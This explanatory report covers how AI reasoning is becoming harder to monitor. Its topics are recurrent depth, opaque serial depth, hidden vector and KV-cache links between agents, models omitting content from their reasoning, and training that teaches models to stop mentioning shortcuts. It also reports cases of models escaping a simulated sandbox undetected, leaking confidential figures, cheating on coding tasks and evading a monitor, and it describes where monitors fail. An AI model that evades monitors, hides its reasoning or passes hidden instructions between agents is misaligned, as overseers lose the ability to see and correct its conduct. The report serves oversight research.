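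In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers.

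### Recurrent depth and the September dispute

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes a token. A model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, works roughly as follows:

1. The first layers process the input as usual.
2. A block of middle layers processes the result, and its output goes back into the same block several times.
3. The last layers turn the final output into probabilities for the next token.

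If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 three times, each token goes through 140 layers of computation, but the developer needs parameters for only 60 layers. If looping lets the model work out six steps of the twelve-step plan per pass, the model needs to write down one intermediate result instead of three.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research and co-wrote the 2023 study of hidden reasoning with Roger. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, reacted with a string of swear words. According to Hashim, some researchers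 think no company should take even a small step of this kind, because they want a norm against giving up monitorability for performance.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper recommending that developers protect monitorability.

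The researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned whether looping, or reusing layers, deserves special concern. He argued that it adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and does not suppress the chain of thought. A larger model could also get by with fewer written steps. On this view, how much a model loops matters more than whether it loops.

### Opaque serial depth

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring this amount by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything readable. In a detailed version by Redwood Research, a token counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or code, and developers have not repurposed it to store something else. The averaged embeddings that CIPHER sends would therefore count as unreadable.

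For an ordinary model, the depth of one pass is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds. Google's small model Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, and a more careful count by Redwood gives 1,954.

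The table applies Redwood's rules to two linked copies of this model, rounding the depth of one pass to 2,000:

| What the sender passes on | Opaque serial depth | Computation linked without text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2,000 | One model's |
| Its final hidden state, which goes into the receiver's first layer | 4,000 | Both models' |
| The same, after 80 passes in vectors | 162,000 | Both models' |
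| Its KV cache for a text it has read | About 2,000 | Both models' |

With text, the depth stays at 2,000 no matter how many tokens the models write or how many agents take part, because each token restarts the count. If the models use hidden states instead, every pass adds to the depth.

Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary models doubles every three to four years. GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before Astra, so ordinary growth alone could have roughly doubled the depth. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra carries out far fewer than 80 passes between tokens. But his figure is a ratio to a model whose depth is not public, and it doesn't show how much of Astra's depth comes from loops or whether several copies of Astra exchange vectors.

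The measure counts text as readable even when training has garbled it, so it would not detect language drift or a message hidden in ordinary wording. It can also overstate depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth is unusually high mainly because of long but tiny calculations that rescale 16 numbers at a time, and Redwood considers this a flaw in its own definition.

### Why depth can miss a shared cache

The last row of the table matters most for systems of several agents. Layer 20 of the receiver can use what the sender stored at layer 20, but after that the receiver has only its remaining layers, just as when a model uses its own cache. The longest chain of computation is therefore about one pass long, even though the sender has sent a large vector message.

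Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that sharing parts of a KV cache could allow worrying hidden communication while increasing depth only slightly. If a hundred agents exchanged caches that contained an instruction to skip a safety check, their depth might look like that of a single model.

Redwood therefore suggests also tracking how much computation a system performs without readable text between its parts. For a hundred agents that exchange caches, this amount is about a hundred times as large as for one agent doing the same amount of work, but if they exchange text, it is the same as for one agent. The measure would detect the link between agents that depth misses, but it would not show what information they exchanged.

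Redwood adds that building models with deep recurrence may take a lot of research and engineering, but getting those models to exchange vectors may then be very easy. A developer could therefore make a team of agents much harder to monitor without building a new model.

### How well models control what they write

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the model doesn't leave out the incriminating parts. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (March 2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues worked with OpenAI to test whether models could leave things out of their reasoning on request. They took problems from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time, and models controlled their final answers much better than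 their reasoning.

Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. Because longer reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compared texts of similar length. Here are the results for 750 to 1,250 tokens:

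| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The text probably didn't encode any reasoning, since OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs in unrelated text. Astra apparently didn't need to write any reasoning to answer.

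These tests measure what a model can do when instructed, and ordinary users rarely give such instructions. But they weaken the earlier reassurance, since a model that can leave out a word on request may also be able to do the same with a plan.

### What models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a problem models can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

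If a model can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, an agent could make a fairly complicated decision and send the other agent only the result. Communicating in text would still prevent the two agents from sharing a long calculation as vectors, but a monitor might see none of the sender's reasoning.

OpenAI also tested how much a monitor could learn from Astra's reasoning when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. In some tests, researchers put a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to decide whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to predict something about Astra's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task.

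A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. The main reason was that Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra's reasoning was long, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a hint changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. (The monitor was itself a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have found its own reasoning easier to interpret.)

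### What OpenAI has disclosed about the causes

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This doesn't rule out that the architecture helped Astra manage without written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the two abilities had increased together. Redwood considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

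In November, OpenAI published a broader study of both abilities, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined how they respond to each part of a model's development:

- Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect.
- Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

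OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its findings partly support both sides of the September dispute. Raschka was right that ordinary improvements can reduce the need for written reasoning, so avoiding loops would not solve the problem. Greenblatt's concern about architecture was also reasonable, since OpenAI's study found that some designs make the problem worse.

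### Rewards that reach the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it mentions taking a shortcut in its written reasoning. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned could not tell the difference. Redwood warns that training directly on a model's reasoning could make that reasoning a less faithful account of what the model does.

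OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when it reasons. But on 6 September he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Two of his three reasons are the abilities that OpenAI tested, controlling the reasoning and working without it. The third is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it hard to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

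This is a particular problem for multi-agent systems. If a developer penalises one agent for telling another to skip a safety check, the first agent may learn to stop giving that instruction or to give it less openly. A private chain of thought that nobody has graded can therefore be better evidence of an agent's intentions than the messages it sends, even though both are in English.

AISI's researchers had warned of such problems in May 2026, when *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some were weakening faster than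 AISI had expected. However, even recent models still struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words.

### What Redwood wants companies to report

Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and that outside experts check the figures. The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company's staff use. Otherwise, a company might invest heavily in an unreadable design before anyone outside could object.

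Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate, because measuring depth can miss a shared cache. Three of Redwood's questions apply directly to pipelines.

If agents exchange latents, which are vectors such as hidden states, a log of their text messages is incomplete. A monitor who finds nothing suspicious in the log can't conclude that nothing suspicious passed between the agents.

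If agents store shared memories as latents, an agent could pick up an instruction that another agent saved days earlier. A monitor who watched only the current conversation would not see where the instruction came from. If the memories were stored as text, the monitor could at least search them.

In LatentMAS and CacheBack, an agent receives parts of another agent's KV cache. A monitor that knew an agent was receiving cache this way could infer that the agent may have read documents or instructions that never appeared in a message.

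A company could answer all three questions without revealing in detail how its models work. The answers would show which links need something other than a text monitor, though not what the vectors contain. A customer who uses agents through an online service can't identify these links alone, because the provider may show text even when the agents exchange vectors.

Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence on monitorability with outside reviewers, for example every six months, and to publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance. Ideally, the policy would include criteria for designs that could lead to unreadable communication between agents. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research goes into designs that allow more unwritten reasoning.

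### Efficiency and trade secrets

Companies have good commercial reasons to make models write less. Fortune (2026) reports that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, when many businesses are complaining about the cost of advanced models. Tests of LatentMAS showed that vector links between agents can also save time. A company that gives up these savings could lose customers to one that doesn't, so a voluntary promise may be hard to keep.

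Reporting would also reveal some trade secrets, since competitors might be able to work out part of a company's design from its depth and other published details. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property but considers this strongly in the public interest. To limit what competitors learn, it suggests that a company could report its depth as a multiple of an open model's, and that outside experts could verify the figure by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture. Employees would need a way to report false answers to those experts.

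In Europe, some of this information may have to go to a regulator anyway. Constantin writes that the EU's code of practice turns the reporting proposed in the 2025 paper into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The filing could help the regulator, but developers who build pipelines from these models would need some of the information too.

### Other ways to monitor agents

Companies can also argue that they don't depend on readable reasoning alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with probes of a model's activations. A second model reviews the activity, further agents investigate, and people respond to the findings. Natural language autoencoders could add short descriptions of those activations. Redwood doubts that methods for reading activations can replace written reasoning soon and expects them to work less well on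 models that do long calculations in vectors.

Monitors can watch actions too. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions were obvious without the reasoning, and a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. Actions are also poor evidence of deliberately bad work, since an honest agent can make the same mistakes.

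AISI tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their reasoning by asking the models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access. In the least protected sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is consistent with long plans being easier to detect, but an agent may not need a long plan to send another agent a short instruction.

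OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra was that it misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this large reduction could be because the monitor missed more of what Astra did. It might miss a misleading report to another agent, for example, even though deleted data would still be visible.

A developer could instead train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested. The reasoning of each had earlier become less monitorable, in one case because the model had learned to evade a monitor.

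Text with high mutual information can still be unreadable to people, because consistently swapping words would not change the mutual information, as Denamganaï proved for reconstruction scores. The improvement in what monitors could detect is therefore better evidence for the method than a higher score on its own objective. For messages between agents, developers would also have to decide what the text should be informative about, because the receiver's next action may matter more to a monitor than the sender's answer.
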